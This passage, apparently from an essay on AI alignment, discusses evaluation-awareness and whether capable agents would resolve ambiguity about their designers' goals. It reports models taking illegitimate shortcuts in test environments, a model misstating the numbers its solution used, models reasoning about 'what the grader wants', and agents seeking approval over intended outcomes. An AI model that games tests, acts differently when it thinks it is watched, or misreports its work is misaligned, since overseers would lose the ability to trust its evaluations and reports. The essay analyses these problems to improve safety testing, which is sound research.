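But a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and the 96% figure alone is no evidence that this one changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent in the middle of a long task runs into something like a warning or restriction and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations, which is the opposite of what we'd expect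 if they were behaving well only for the test.

The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A test meant to reveal a model's goal may therefore partly measure how well the model guesses the tester's goal.

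In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) found a larger effect from adding one sentence to the prompt. The environment tempted models to take an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it.

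The result is tentative, comes from one environment, and has two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may avoid shortcuts when it has reason to think someone is measuring them. Or the added sentence, which mentions behaviour as well as testing, may have made it clearer that the shortcut was unwanted. The second explanation would fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings. A researcher could distinguish between them by trying one sentence that mentions only a test and another that mentions only the unwanted shortcut.

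Tests can also be built from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using people's conversations with a recently deployed model, with identifying details removed, to simulate the release of a new one. This should make the new model less likely to detect that it is being tested, and it covers situations that no one at the company would have thought to write. It can't cover situations that have never come up, which is a serious gap if the intended and proxy goals lead to different behavior only in rare cases or only once systems gain new abilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that actively search for failures.

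### Whether a capable agent would ask

Large language models have learned from human writing what theft, honesty and coins are, whereas the CoinRun agent probably had no representation of the coin. A designer may therefore only need to point a language model to a concept it already has, which should take far less outside information than teaching the concept from scratch. The documents used in alignment midtraining are one way to do this.

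In one task, Canavan and colleagues tested methods for telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Nearly all the methods did badly when malicious examples made up 1% of the training set or were missing altogether. One exception was a probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe had apparently learned something general enough to apply to computer security. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%, and on the political claims the same kind of probe followed political leaning. Perhaps picking out the intended concept gets easier as models grow, but this is only one dataset.

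A more ambitious hope is that a capable agent will notice and resolve the ambiguity without the designer having to foresee anything. A commenter on the announcement of the ACE result in CoinRun defended this hope, arguing that an AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can do science reliably, and that science requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same data and finding a way to decide between them. When such an AI first encountered a moved coin, the commenter argued, it would give "get the coin" and "go right" roughly equal weight, then try each one or ask a person if one was available. An AI that couldn't do this also couldn't do much to improve itself, so it would be less dangerous unless it had something like superhuman persuasion or control of weapons.

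The part about ability is convincing. An agent that can do science can surely notice when two goals call for different actions. In the new CoinRun levels, trying each goal wouldn't reveal which one was intended, because those levels gave no reward, but asking would.

Whether the agent has any reason to ask is a separate matter, and depends on what it is already trying to achieve. Suppose it gives probability $p(g)$ to each possible intention $g$ of its designers. Let $U_g(a)$ be how well action $a$ serves the agent's own goal if $g$ is what they intended. Learning $g$ before acting is worth

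$$\sum_g p(g)\max_a U_g(a)\;-\;\max_a\sum_g p(g)\,U_g(a).$$

Suppose the agent has time to reach either the coin or the end wall, but not both. If its goal is to do what its designers intended, it scores 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. If the designers are equally likely to have intended the coin or the wall, the agent scores 1 by asking first and 0.5 on average by guessing, so it should ask unless asking lowers its score by more than 0.5. If the agent's goal is to go right, $U_g(a)$ is the same for every $g$. The two terms are then equal, so learning the answer doesn't raise its score. Even if it were certain that its designers wanted the coin, it could still go right.

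The commenter's argument therefore works for an agent that already treats its training as evidence about what people want, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Baines and colleagues' AI clerk still endorsed the rules it had stopped following, so a model can represent the intended motive without acting on it.

An agent whose goal is a high score would also have a reason to investigate, but it would be trying to find out what the grader rewards. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models already reason about "what the grader wants". Where the grader rewards what the designer intended, this agent might ask the same questions and act on the answers in the same way as an agent that wants to do what the designer intended.

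Current behaviour gives some support to both sides. In peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 took illegitimate shortcuts in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next best model, so training seems to be bringing models closer to what people want. But some of those runs at first looked like grading mistakes, because the model had said its solution used different numbers from the ones in its code. And the agents in *PersonaCUABench* rarely asked questions, even though asking would have taken little effort.

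Designers could try to train the intended goal directly by rewarding agents that ask when instructions are ambiguous and then do as they are told. That may well work in most cases. But "do what the designers intend" and "do what the designers will approve of" lead to the same behaviour whenever the designers judge the result correctly. The two goals differ when a result looks good but isn't, and the designers would then reward the agent that seeks approval.
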